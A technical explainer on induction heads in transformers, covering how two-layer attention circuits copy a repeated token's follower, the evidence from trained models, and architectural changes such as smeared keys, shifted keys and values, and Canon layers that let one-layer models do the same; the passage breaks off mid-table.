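Give the residual stream one part for the token at each position and another for its predecessor. The second part is empty at first. The previous-token head finds the position before it from the position encoding, reads the token there and writes it into the predecessor part. The second-layer head computes its query from the token part and its key from the predecessor part, with a score of 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. From position 5, it gets:

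| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | A | B | C | D | A |
| Predecessor part | empty | empty | A | B | C | D |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.9998 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, B gets 22,026/22,031 of the attention. If the OV circuit adds 5 to the logit of a token that gets full attention, B's logit rises by almost exactly 5 and each other letter's logit rises by less than 0.001.

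With the same matrices, the first layer writes the predecessors C, B, A and D at positions 2 to 5 of the sequence C B A D A. The score of 10 moves to position 4, and the second-layer head copies D. Unlike any first-layer head, this head can attend correctly in both sequences, because the predecessors that the first layer writes at positions 2 and 4 differ between them.

The previous-token head doesn't have to put all its attention on the previous token. Suppose it puts 80 per cent there and 10 per cent each on the current token and the token two back. The score for B falls to 8, and a few other positions near an A get about 1, but B still receives more than 99 per cent of the induction head's attention.

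Text length has a larger effect. The models in the 2021 paper could read 2,048 tokens. At that length, a score of 10 against 2,047 zeros gives the right position only about 91.5 per cent of the attention. Raising the score to 16 brings this back to 99.98 per cent. Longer texts therefore need somewhat larger scores but no additional heads, unlike the two-head solution for one layer.

The head has to attend somewhere even when the current token hasn't occurred before. Elhage and colleagues found that their induction heads attend to the start token in this case and do nothing. In the example, giving the start token a fixed score of 5 has this effect. When D first appears, at position 4, the start token gets 97 per cent of the attention and the head writes almost nothing. At position 5, the match scores higher than the start token, and B still gets 99 per cent of the attention.

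If A has occurred several times, every position after an A scores 10 and the head divides its attention equally among them. The output favors the most frequent follower, which may be useful in ordinary text but breaks the formal rule that the follower of the most recent A counts. In their hand-built version, Yang and colleagues restore the rule with a small bias of $1/(j+1)$ at position $j$, which they add if the first match should win and subtract if the last should. Near the thousandth token, this bias differs by only about a millionth between neighboring positions, so the scores have to be multiplied by several million before softmax gives the later position clearly more weight. Solving the task exactly on every sequence therefore requires much finer distinctions than continuing most repeated phrases.

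### Looking up a position instead

The exercises from Transformer Circuits Thread describe another way to build an induction head, which they call pointer arithmetic. It uses Q-composition and works as follows on A B C D A:

1. A first-layer head at position 5 looks for another A. Its own position matches perfectly, so the score includes a penalty for attending to itself. The head attends to position 1.
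2. It copies the position code from there, not the token. The vector at position 5 now contains "position 1".
3. A second-layer head reads this code into its query, shifts it forward by one and compares it with the position codes of the sources. It attends to position 2 and copies B.

Sine and cosine codes make the shift easy. If the code for position $n$ is $(\cos \omega n, \sin \omega n)$, rotating it by the angle $\omega$ gives the code for $n+1$, and its dot product with the code for position $j$ is

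$$\cos\big(\omega(n+1-j)\big)$$

which is largest at $j = n+1$. With $\omega$ at 45 degrees and $n = 1$, position 2 scores 1, its neighbours score 0.71 and position 4 scores 0. Multiplying all the scores by 40 gives position 2 more than 99.99 per cent of the attention. A single wave of this kind repeats every eight positions, so a model needs several with different frequencies for a longer text.

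This method also needs two layers, because the second head can't form its query until another head has found the earlier A. The copying in step 2 is possible only if the residual stream contains position codes, so the method can't work in Elhage and colleagues' models or in models with rotary encoding. K-composition works in both, because it moves a token's identity.

According to *induction heads illustrated*, a forum post with diagrams of both circuits, position-based heads seem to form less easily, even where they are possible. Repeated tokens also cause them more trouble. Suppose A has occurred at positions 1 and 3 and the first-layer head attends to both equally. The average of the two position codes points to position 2, so the position-based head attends one step further on, to position 3, which holds A itself rather than a token that followed it. A K-composition head would only split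 its attention between the two tokens that followed A. A position-based head avoids the error only if the first-layer head attends to a single occurrence.

### Anthropic's two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues looked for these mechanisms in a trained two-layer model without MLPs. To find out which heads compose, they multiplied the matrices of each first-layer head and each second-layer head and measured the size of the product. For K-composition, the measure was

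$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^h \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^g \rVert_F}$$

minus the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. The subscript $F$ denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the diagram they published, only K-composition stood out, between one first-layer head and several heads in the second layer. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token and a little to the current token and the one two back. Most of the other heads took no substantial part in composition and behaved roughly like the skip-trigram heads of a one-layer model.

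The second-layer heads behaved like induction heads on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into pieces, and when "D" came up again, these heads attended to the "urs" that had followed it before. This is weak evidence on its own, because the model may have memorized parts of such a well-known paragraph. Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads again attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

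"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also tests this explanation against the weights. If the explanation is right, the matching table $M$ and the OV table should both map tokens to themselves, so that the head finds the predecessor that equals the current token and copies what it finds. The paper treats mostly positive eigenvalues as a sign of such a table, as it does for copying heads in one-layer models. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on this measure for both tables.

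Elhage and colleagues noted that this might be circular, since they had selected the heads for their large K-composition. They answered that a large product can just as well have negative eigenvalues, and that the selection did not favor positive eigenvalues in the OV tables. The answer holds, but it needs some care because of an error found after publication.

The error was in a library for multiplying large matrices. The products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a program can find them faster by using the smaller product. The library also used this shortcut for the Frobenius norm, which can differ between the two products. For example, multiplying the row $(1, 1)$ by the column $(1, -1)$ gives 0, but multiplying the column by the row gives a 2 × 2 matrix with norm 2. Chris Olah explained in a correction that the diagram had instead measured how much the induction head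 builds its query from the same part of the residual stream that the previous-token head copies. An induction head should do this, so the diagram showed induction and filtered out most other composition.

The selection was therefore closer to the eigenvalue test than Elhage and colleagues had realized. But a norm is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish a table that favors equal tokens from one that disfavors them. The positive signs of the eigenvalues therefore still count as evidence.

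The corrected diagram shows more composition than the original. The link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Olah noted that this fits the paper's earlier findings in other models, where induction heads often use more than the minimal circuit. The two-head circuit therefore correctly describes how this model can do induction, but it leaves out some of the inputs its induction heads use.

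For V-composition, Elhage and colleagues had a separate test that didn't depend on the diagram. Each virtual head looked unimportant, but there are many of them and they might matter together. To remove them all at once, the researchers ran the model several times:

1. In the first run, they recorded every head's attention weights.
2. In the second, they forced the heads to use those weights, saved each head's output, and passed zeros on in its place. No head could then receive anything from another, and the loss reflected the direct path alone.
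3. In the third, they passed on the saved outputs instead. This added the effect of each head acting alone on the embeddings.
4. A further run of the same kind added the paths through two heads.

The last step improved the loss only slightly. Most of the benefit from attention came from individual heads in the second layer. The procedure holds the attention weights fixed, which leaves Q- and K-composition intact, so the result is compatible with induction heads that depend entirely on K-composition. The result also comes from only one small model. Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, because the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers.

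The previous-token head is easy to misjudge in such an analysis. On its own, it appears only to look one token back, and the induction head's attention pattern alone does not show how the induction head found its target. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient-based methods may also miss the connection. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, small changes to the key there hardly affect the output, so the token before that position appears unimportant.

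### Circuits written out by hand

Later papers specify the whole circuit matrix by matrix, which shows that two layers are enough without having to interpret a trained model. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) treats each matrix as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. If $u$ has length 1, the matrix $v u^\top$ maps $u$ to $v$ and any vector orthogonal to $u$ to zero. A sum of such matrices can store many pairs as long as the input vectors are nearly orthogonal, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space are. In 128 dimensions, which the paper mostly uses, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 typically has a magnitude of about 0.09.

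Let $p_t$ be the code for position $t$, $e_k$ the embedding of token $k$, and $u_k$ the vector that raises the logit of $k$. With one head per layer, three matrices are enough:

$$W^{1} = \sum_{t} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W^{2} = \sum_{k} e_k\, \big(W_{OV}^1 e_k\big)^\top, \qquad W_O^{2} = \sum_{k} u_k\, \big(W_V^2 e_k\big)^\top$$

$W^1$ and $W^2$ serve as $W_{QK}$ in the two layers. $W^1$ gives a high score to the position just before the current one. $W^2$ matches the current token with the vector $W_{OV}^1 e_k$, which the first head writes at the position after each $k$, and $W_O^2$ turns the token found there into a prediction. Bietti and colleagues left $W_{OV}^1$ at its random starting values. A random matrix maps $e_k$ to a new direction nearly orthogonal to all the embeddings, and this direction labels a position as "preceded by $k$". The model therefore doesn't need to reserve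 part of the residual stream for predecessors, the way the worked example does.

After training, the matrices of a model with this design stored mostly these pairs, and the model predicted repeated pairs almost perfectly. It learned $W^1$ much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones, probably because a token usually first appears early in the text, and finding that first appearance is enough.

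The sum in $W^2$ has one term per token, so a head can match some tokens and not others. Bietti and colleagues saw this in a more standard two-layer transformer. The head worked only for certain tokens if those were the only ones whose followers were useful to look up during training, but it worked for any repeated token if the set of such tokens varied from one text to the next. Learning the general rule "match whatever the current token is" therefore depends on training data in which the rule helps prediction across the vocabulary.

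Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, proved a result for texts of any length. Their model also has two layers with one head each and no MLP. In the first layer, the head ignores the tokens and scores positions purely by distance. The mask hides the current token, the previous one scores 0, and each step further back costs another $p$. The previous token then gets a weight of at least

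$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-p} + e^{-2p} + \cdots} = 1 - e^{-p}$$

which is more than 0.9999 for $p = 10$, however long the text is. The second layer ignores position and compares the current token with each predecessor. Wang and colleagues showed that the error of the whole model is at most a constant divided by $e^p$. The vectors need to be only twice as long as those for single tokens, to hold each token and its predecessor. With more heads in the first layer, both their construction and the one in *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) can match several preceding tokens at once.

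The independence from length applies to their own definition of an induction head, which is softer than the formal task. This definition weights every earlier occurrence of the current token equally and spreads some attention over positions that don't match. For a fixed matching strength, the share of attention on those non-matching positions grows with the text, as in the example with 2,048 tokens. Their model reproduces this soft rule equally well at any length, but the rule gives the right answer less weight in longer texts unless the matching strength increases.

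### The smallest trained version

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* shows that a trained two-layer model can closely resemble hand-built induction circuits. The model was trained to match items with their labels and has only 32 tokens and 32 positions, so one picture per matrix shows all the weights that matter. Each picture has a single prominent diagonal line. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and retrieves its token. In the second, the current token attends to the position whose retrieved token matches it, and the output matrix then produces the token at that position.

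The paper also analyzes a simplified model whose training can be followed mathematically. It proves that training can change the weights in only 19 ways, each described by one number, whatever the size of the model. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that each training step uses the entire data distribution, and that the data look the same from every direction. In experiments, 3 of the 19 numbers became large, and these correspond to the three diagonals. A model allowed to learn only these three formed an induction head slightly sooner than one that could learn all 19. The time needed to form an induction head grew with the square of the context length.

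So at least in this setting, gradient descent can find the minimal circuit without help from any other mechanism. The simplified model is a favorable setting because every item and its label have related position codes, and each layer stores its output in a separate place instead of adding it to a shared stream. A language model has neither advantage, and the additional composition in Anthropic's model suggests that its induction heads use more than these three ingredients.

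### Any earlier layer will do

In a two-layer model, the previous-token head and the induction head must be in neighbouring layers, but in a deeper model the induction head can be many layers later and still read the label "preceded by A". Elhage and colleagues call the products of one layer's output matrices and another's input matrices virtual weights, which connect any two layers directly. Apart from rescaling by layer normalisation, $W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g$ is the same whether $g$ is one layer before $h$ or twenty.

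Layers between the two heads can interfere with the predecessor label. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons clear space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what they read. If they erase the label this way, later heads can't use it. The only strict requirement is that the previous-token head be in an earlier layer than the induction head. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and a K-composition induction head could be in any of them except the first.

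## Training one-layer and deeper models side by side, 2022 to 2026

If induction heads need two attention layers and matter for prediction, a trained one-layer model should make noticeably worse use of earlier text than a deeper one. Olsson and colleagues looked for this difference in March 2022 by comparing 34 transformers during training. Early on, every standard model with two or more layers abruptly formed induction heads and became much better at using context. The one-layer models showed no such change. This fits the argument from attention scores, but a model can also fail at a task it is capable of doing, and the later experiments help distinguish these cases.

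### The models and the two scores

Olsson and colleagues trained small models with one to six layers, each depth with and without MLPs. These models had a residual stream of 768 numbers, 12 heads per layer and a context window of 8,192 tokens. The researchers trained them on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of each. Six larger models had 4 to 40 layers and between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained only once, and models that shared a dataset received the same examples in the same order.

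The comparison uses two scores. A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, in nats. The in-context learning score is the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. This score measures how much a model's predictions improve with 450 more tokens of context, whatever mechanism the model uses.

The prefix-matching score depends on the induction mechanism. It is the average share of attention that a head gives, on repeated random tokens, to the token an induction head should attend to. A first-layer head could score highly only by always attending a fixed distance back that happened to fit the length of the repeated block, and training on ordinary text does little to encourage that.

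### The phase change

Early in training, the in-context learning score was below 0.15 nats in all the models. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats in the models with more than one layer and then stayed there, but it never rose much in the one-layer models. A score of 0.4 nats means that a model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. At 0.15 nats, the ratio is only 1.16.

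Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window, again in all models except the one-layer ones. Olsson and colleagues call the whole event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. It causes a visible bump in the training loss, even though the loss averages over so many tokens that most new abilities would not show up in it. In the small models, the loss curve also first separates from that of a one-layer model at this bump.

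Predictions changed most for tokens in repeated phrases. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both changes.

The training schedule doesn't explain the jump. In the paper's description of the small models, their phase change comes somewhat earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. This overlaps with the end of a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens. But the one-layer models had the same schedule and data and showed no jump. The researchers also retrained the small models on a dataset of only books and saw the same pattern.

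The timing is less certain for the larger models. Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each, taken at doubling intervals, so for most of these models only one snapshot falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Changes that happen at different times between two consecutive snapshots may look simultaneous.

The final score hardly depends on model size, which is the most puzzling finding. A two-layer model and a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters both reach about 0.4 nats. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage in the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't cover. Olsson and colleagues think the same 0.4 nats may be harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, so the constant score doesn't show that large and small models use context in the same way.

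### Removing heads from trained models

Timing alone can't show that induction heads cause the improvement. The phase change may be when a model first learns to pass information between layers, and induction heads may be only one of several mechanisms that become possible then. Olsson and colleagues therefore also removed heads from the small models, one at a time, and remeasured the in-context learning score after each removal. They did this more than 50,000 times across heads and snapshots.

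In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, probably because the model became worse at ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for the induction heads to predict correctly.

Like the 2021 test of virtual heads, these ablations left the attention patterns of later heads unchanged, so removing a previous-token head didn't change where the induction head attended. They show that the later head produces the benefit, but not how much that head depends on the first layer.

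Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research supplied some of the missing evidence in a comment published with the paper. In Redwood's two-layer models, he replaced the attention scores of individual heads with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss remained. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to any token that follows an earlier copy of the current one (the B in "A B … A") preserved about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10 per cent. The two-layer circuit therefore accounts for most, but not all, of what these heads do.

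For models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues call the ablation evidence only suggestive, because attention and MLP layers can jointly produce in-context learning. In their six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score. They didn't run the ablations on the larger models, because the compute required grows faster than model size.

### Three explanations for a one-layer failure

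Olsson and colleagues call the one-layer result "pretty weak evidence by itself", because one-layer models might differ from deeper ones in many ways. For example, their models had 12 heads per layer, so the one-layer models had half as many heads as the two-layer models. They therefore altered a one-layer model so that each key included the preceding token, which tests the effect of this missing information more directly than changing the depth does.

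When a one-layer model fails where a two-layer model succeeds, there are three possible explanations:

- **It cannot represent the solution.** No setting of its weights would do the task.
- **Training does not find the solution.** Suitable weights exist, but gradient descent doesn't reach them in the time available.
- **The test is too narrow.** The model fails a test for one mechanism, or under one set of conditions, but could produce the behaviour in another way or elsewhere.

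The prefix-matching score measures a mechanism that a first-layer head can't have, so the flat score of the one-layer models is weak evidence about what they can do by other means. The in-context learning score is more informative because any other method of using distant context would also have raised it. The low result makes it unlikely that one-layer models trained in this way find an equally good substitute on ordinary text.

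Size is also unlikely to explain why the one-layer models failed, because the score doesn't keep rising with size among the deeper models. Too little training is possible but not very plausible, since the small one-layer models trained for at least twice as long as the deeper ones needed. But all the models had the same width and number of heads, so the results can't show whether a much wider layer would contain a solution, or whether training would find it.

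### A model that can do the task may not have learned it yet

In 2023, Bietti and colleagues reported that one-layer transformers were hard to train on a synthetic task that their two-layer model learned almost perfectly. Because the data were synthetic, the researchers knew which predictions required a lookup, unlike in the 2022 comparison. But their result doesn't show whether a one-layer solution doesn't exist or gradient descent fails to find it.

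Work on two-layer models gives the clearest explanation of why a solution might exist and yet take long to learn. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained attention-only models with two layers, eight heads per layer and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Each input had five tokens: a picture of a handwritten character, its label, another picture, its label, and one of the two pictures again. The model had to give the repeated picture's label. There were 50 characters and five labels, and the pairing of characters with labels changed from one sequence to the next, so memorising the pairings didn't help.

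Random guessing among the five labels would give 20 per cent accuracy. The models soon reached 50 per cent by choosing between the two labels in the sequence, and stayed there for a while. Then the loss dropped sharply, second-layer heads began to attend to the correct label, and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent. The trained models also did well on 100 characters that were not in the training data.

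Singh and colleagues then stopped the first-layer heads from contributing directly to the output, but still let them supply the second layer with what it needed for the lookup. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 points, to 99.98 per cent. The same intervention did more damage earlier in training. The first layer's direct output therefore helped before the circuit formed, perhaps as skip-trigrams, and hardly mattered afterwards. The second layer still needed the first for previous-token information.

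The plateau at 50 per cent is a warning about failed training runs. These models had enough layers to solve the task, but anyone who stopped training on the plateau would have concluded that they couldn't. Singh and colleagues explain the delay by three parts that are useful only together: copying the previous token forward, matching the query to that copy, and copying the label to the output. A simplified version of their model, with one number for each part, has the loss

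$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -(1 - abc)\,bc$$

The best value of the product $abc$ is 1. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the gradient on $a$ has a size of about 0.01, so $a$ hardly moves. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the gradient is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Each part therefore learns slowly until the others are in place, and then all of them improve quickly.

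Singh and colleagues confirmed this in the transformer by fixing some parts at their ideal behaviour from the start of training. With only the label copying left to learn, the loss fell smoothly, without the plateau. They also trained models with only one active head in the second layer. All of these reached near-perfect accuracy, though somewhat later than the full model.

These results also affect how to interpret the 2022 ablations. In the full model, the strongest induction head could reach 98 per cent accuracy by itself, but the other heads together also reached about 98 per cent without it. Removing one head at a time can therefore understate the importance of induction heads. An error in that direction doesn't weaken the finding that they dominate in small attention-only models.

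All these models have two layers, so the experiment doesn't show what one layer can do. Even if it had included one-layer models, five tokens would be too few to show that one layer is not enough. The two-head solution for A B C D A also works for pictures and labels if the model can adjust its scores by position.

### Gaussian Match-and-Copy

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, compared models of different depths on a task designed to rule out shortcuts. The context consists of random vectors drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The last vector, the query, is correlated with only one context vector, at a random position. The model has to output a fixed linear transformation of the vector *after* the match. No association carries over from one sequence to the next, and the matching vector can be identified only by its correlation with the query.

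In the standard settings, the context has 8 or 16 vectors of 16 or 32 numbers each. The correlation between corresponding numbers in the query and its match is between about 0.59 and 0.83. The transformers use the design of GPT-2 or Llama 3, with a residual stream of 288 numbers, nine heads per layer and an MLP, and train for 1,000 steps of 512 sequences each. The score is the mean squared error. A model that always outputs zero has an error of about 1.01, and noise in the target keeps the average error from going below 0.01.

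Models with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers all learned the task. Their error stayed level, dropped sharply, then levelled off again. During the drop, their best previous-token and induction heads approached perfect scores. In one two-layer run, no head had a notable score at step 120, but by step 200 the first layer had specialised in previous tokens and the second in induction. One-layer models never solved the task, although some of their heads began to develop weak versions of either pattern.

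This experiment is stronger evidence against the explanation that the test is too narrow than against the other two. The error measures only the output, so any method that worked would have given a one-layer model a low error. The two-layer models had also learned something general. When Gonon and colleagues froze the attention blocks of a trained model and retrained only its input and output layers, the model quickly learned to match pictures with labels.

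Gonon and colleagues conclude that the solution requires heads in at least two layers. For the circuit they found, it does. But for a context of eight vectors, a single layer with eight heads could also do the task, provided that the heads can pick out the match cleanly and adjust their scores by position:

1. For each position $h$ from 1 to 7, one head gives a score of 20 to the vector that matches the query, unless it is at position $h$. The head adds 10 to the score of position $h+1$, and everything else scores 0 or less.
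2. If the match is at position $h$, the head attends to position $h+1$ and copies the correct vector. If the match is anywhere else, it copies the match itself.
3. The seven heads together therefore write the correct vector once and the match six times.
4. An eighth head attends to the match and subtracts it six times, leaving only the correct vector.

The trained models had nine heads, one more than this method needs. The method would be less accurate on the real task, because the query only resembles its match and the last step multiplies any error. Rotary encoding, which Llama 3 uses, also makes it harder to adjust scores by position. But the method shows that a failure on eight vectors doesn't prove that no one-layer solution exists. Gradient descent may have no easy way to reach a solution in which eight heads must cancel one another's errors.

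Other training settings might help one-layer transformers learn, since some of the settings Gonon and colleagues tried prevented even deeper models from learning. They separately trained recurrent networks and other models without attention for 30 times as many steps, but these models still did much worse than transformers. Training one-layer transformers of various widths for 30 times as many steps would show whether they just learn slowly.

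More training runs can make a missed solution less likely, but they can't exclude one. The method above needs as many heads as there are vectors in the context, so it would take 1,024 heads at the longest context the researchers tried with deeper models. Only a proof can rule out a smaller one-layer method, as the 2024 size bound does for the formal induction task.

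## One-layer models whose keys include the preceding token

If one-layer models cannot form induction heads because their keys lack information about the preceding token, supplying that information should remove the need for a second layer. Olsson and colleagues tested this by altering their models' keys.

### Smeared keys

In this "smeared key" design, each head computes its keys as usual and then mixes each key with the one before it:

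$$\hat{k}_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own value of $s$ between 0 and 1. The first token's key and all queries and values are unchanged. The change adds only 12 trainable numbers to a layer with 12 heads.

Leaving out position encoding and the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the attention score becomes

$$q_i \cdot \hat{k}_j = s\,(q_i \cdot k_j) + (1-s)\,(q_i \cdot k_{j-1})$$

The term $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the ordinary first-layer score. The term $q_i \cdot k_{j-1}$ compares the current token with the token before the source, which is the comparison an induction head needs. A standard transformer makes this comparison through K-composition.

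Take A B C D A again, with a start token at position 0. Suppose the dot product of a query and a key is 10 if their tokens are equal and 0 otherwise, and $s = 0.2$. For the query at the last position, B scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 because A comes before it. Each A scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 because it matches the current token, and all other positions score 0. B therefore gets $e^{8-2}$, or about 400, times the weight of the earlier A, and 99.4 per cent of the total attention. Each value contains only the token at its own position, so the head copies B. In C B A D A, D follows the earlier A, so it scores 8 and the head copies it.

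The result depends on $s$, because both terms use the same query and key matrices. At $s = 0.5$, B and the earlier A would both score 5, and at higher values the head would attend more to A than to B. A head that matches equal tokens in this way can do induction only if training brings $s$ well below 0.5.

Smearing also removes an assumption behind the arguments about standard one-layer models. The two-sequence proof relied on position 2 having the same key in A B C D A and C B A D A, but the smeared key at that position contains A in the first sequence and C in the second. Derivation 2 needed each term in the softmax sum to depend on a single source token so that odd and even positions could be separated. With smearing, each term depends on two neighbouring tokens.

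When Olsson and colleagues trained models with smeared keys, in-context learning formed in one-layer models, which had shown no phase change with ordinary keys. In models with two or more layers, it formed earlier than with ordinary keys. The earlier start makes sense if part of the usual delay is the time needed to learn a previous-token head.

Olsson and colleagues pointed out that if induction heads were only one of several major causes, some of the improvement should have come early and the rest at the usual time. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, but were more cautious about large models, where other mechanisms may contribute or take over later in training. Smeared keys also let a head learn other patterns of two neighbouring source tokens, so some of the one-layer model's gain may not come from induction.

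### Shifted keys and values

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, extended the mixing to values:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

Each head learns the four coefficients. The two in each pair start out adding up to 1, but training can make either negative or larger than 1. An induction head needs mostly $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_1$, so that it finds a position by the preceding token and copies the token at that position. A head with mostly $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_2$ instead finds a token and copies the one before it.

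Xu and colleagues proved that one layer with one such head can compute a soft induction rule exactly. The rule is close to the one Wang and colleagues had approximated with two layers, but adds a distance penalty that favours recent matches. The shifted version also needs vectors half as long, because it doesn't have to store a token and its predecessor side by side. Because the proof assumes infinite precision, it shows that the architecture can express the soft rule, but not how much precision a real model would need to pick the most recent match every time.

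They also ran a true one-layer test, using random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens in which a token that reappeared was always followed by the same token as before. The models used the Llama design, with MLPs and vectors of 1,024 numbers. A standard one-layer model had great difficulty learning the task, while a standard two-layer model and a one-layer model with shifted keys and values both learned it perfectly. The shifted model learned much faster than the two-layer model despite having half as many parameters. A standard four-layer model learned no faster than the two-layer one.

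In a control task, the models had to memorize which token followed each of about 200 fixed pairs, which a standard one-layer transformer can also do. The shift neither helped nor hurt on this task, which suggests that it doesn't make every kind of learning easier.

In full-sized language models, the benefit was smaller. The shift raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 36.5 to 38.6 in a model with 2.9 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, and from 38.1 to 38.8 in one with 19 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. Both comparisons used private data and one run per model, although the shift lowered training loss in all five repeated runs with 1.5 billion parameters.

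These models have many layers and could form induction heads anyway, so the gains may come from faster learning or from something other than induction. The coefficients in the trained 2.9-billion-parameter model are consistent with both explanations. Of its 128 key-value pairs, only 17 gave more weight to the preceding token's key and the current token's value, as an induction head would. Another 102 favoured the key and value of the same token.

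### Short convolutions and Canon layers

Other architectures mix neighbouring tokens with a short convolution, a weighted sum over the current position and a few before it. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, traces the idea to the "shift-SSM" component of the H3 architecture. Mamba and several linear-attention models also use short convolutions. These models compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of comparing the current token with every earlier one. Primer, a modified transformer, applies short convolutions to queries, keys and values.

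Allen-Zhu generalized the component into what he calls a Canon layer, after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody with a delay:

$$h'_t = \sum_{m=0}^{3} w_m \odot h_{t-m}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so each coordinate has its own four weights. The version he mostly uses also adds the original $h_t$ back in. A transformer layer has four places for such a step: before attention; on the queries, keys and values; before the MLP; and inside the MLP. In a one-layer model, only the first two can help a head choose where to attend, because they come before the attention scores are computed.

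Using a separate weight for each coordinate gives a head more freedom than smeared keys do. Some coordinates can carry mostly the current token and others mostly its predecessor, so the head can match the predecessor and ignore the source token. Allen-Zhu found that even fixed random weights helped considerably, but that using the same weight for all coordinates, such as 0.4 for the previous token and 0.2 for the one before that, could make a model worse. Random weights give each distance a different pattern across coordinates, which lets later matrices separate the tokens.

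For a true one-layer test, Allen-Zhu used a simple token-copying task with 500 tokens:

| Model | Width needed |
|---|---|
| One layer | 128 |
| Two layers | 16 |
| One layer with Canon | 16 |

At a width of 16, both the two-layer model and the one-layer model with Canon reached 100 per cent. The ordinary one-layer model needed eight times that width to do the task. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that attention can gather most of the context into one position, where the MLP does the lookup. He therefore notes that the usual requirement of two layers isn't a strict lower bound.

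This success seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' test, in which the one-layer model failed with vectors of 1,024 numbers. But the tests used different data and training, and a model may fail to learn a solution even when it is large enough to represent it, so neither width is a general threshold for one-layer recall.

A window of four tokens can also support longer matches. *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (2024) defines an N-gram version of associative recall, where the model must find an earlier copy of the last $N$ tokens and return the token that followed it. If the queries contain the last $N$ tokens and the keys contain the $N$ tokens before each source, one head has enough information to do this. Canon's window allows this for up to three tokens. Xu and colleagues tried mixing in two or three preceding tokens instead of one, but this didn't improve their language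 models' performance.

The large-scale tests of Canon all use deep models. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon scored 62.4 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 60.6 without it, and needed about 30 per cent fewer training tokens to reach the same score. The Canon models also applied rotary encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so these gains come from the two changes together. Allen-Zhu also reports that two much larger models from 2026 use short convolutions inside attention, Marin on keys and Inkling on keys and values.

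A model with access to the preceding token still can't recall reliably if it can't look up earlier positions precisely. In the same experiments, linear models with Canon matched or beat transformers on standard benchmarks, but every linear model did worse than transformers of the same size at retrieving a person's birth year from 500 tokens of text. A convolution can put A's identity next to B, but a model with a fixed-size memory may have lost the pair by the time A appears again.

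### Momentum Attention

Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, a preprint from February, approaches the problem through an analogy with physics. The difference between a token's query and the previous token's query serves as a kind of velocity, and the model adds a multiple $\gamma$ of it to the query. It does the same to the keys and leaves the values alone:

$$\hat{q}_i = q_i + \gamma(q_i - q_{i-1}), \qquad \hat{k}_j = k_j + \gamma(k_j - k_{j-1})$$

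Maitra reports that a one-layer model with $\gamma = 4$ reached 83.4 per cent accuracy on associative recall, compared with 1.2 per cent, or random chance, for an ordinary one-layer model. A score well above chance is plausible, since the keys now contain the preceding token. But multiplying out the attention score gives a different explanation from the one in the preprint:

| Term | Coefficient | Value at $\gamma = 4$ | Compares |
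|---|---|---|---|
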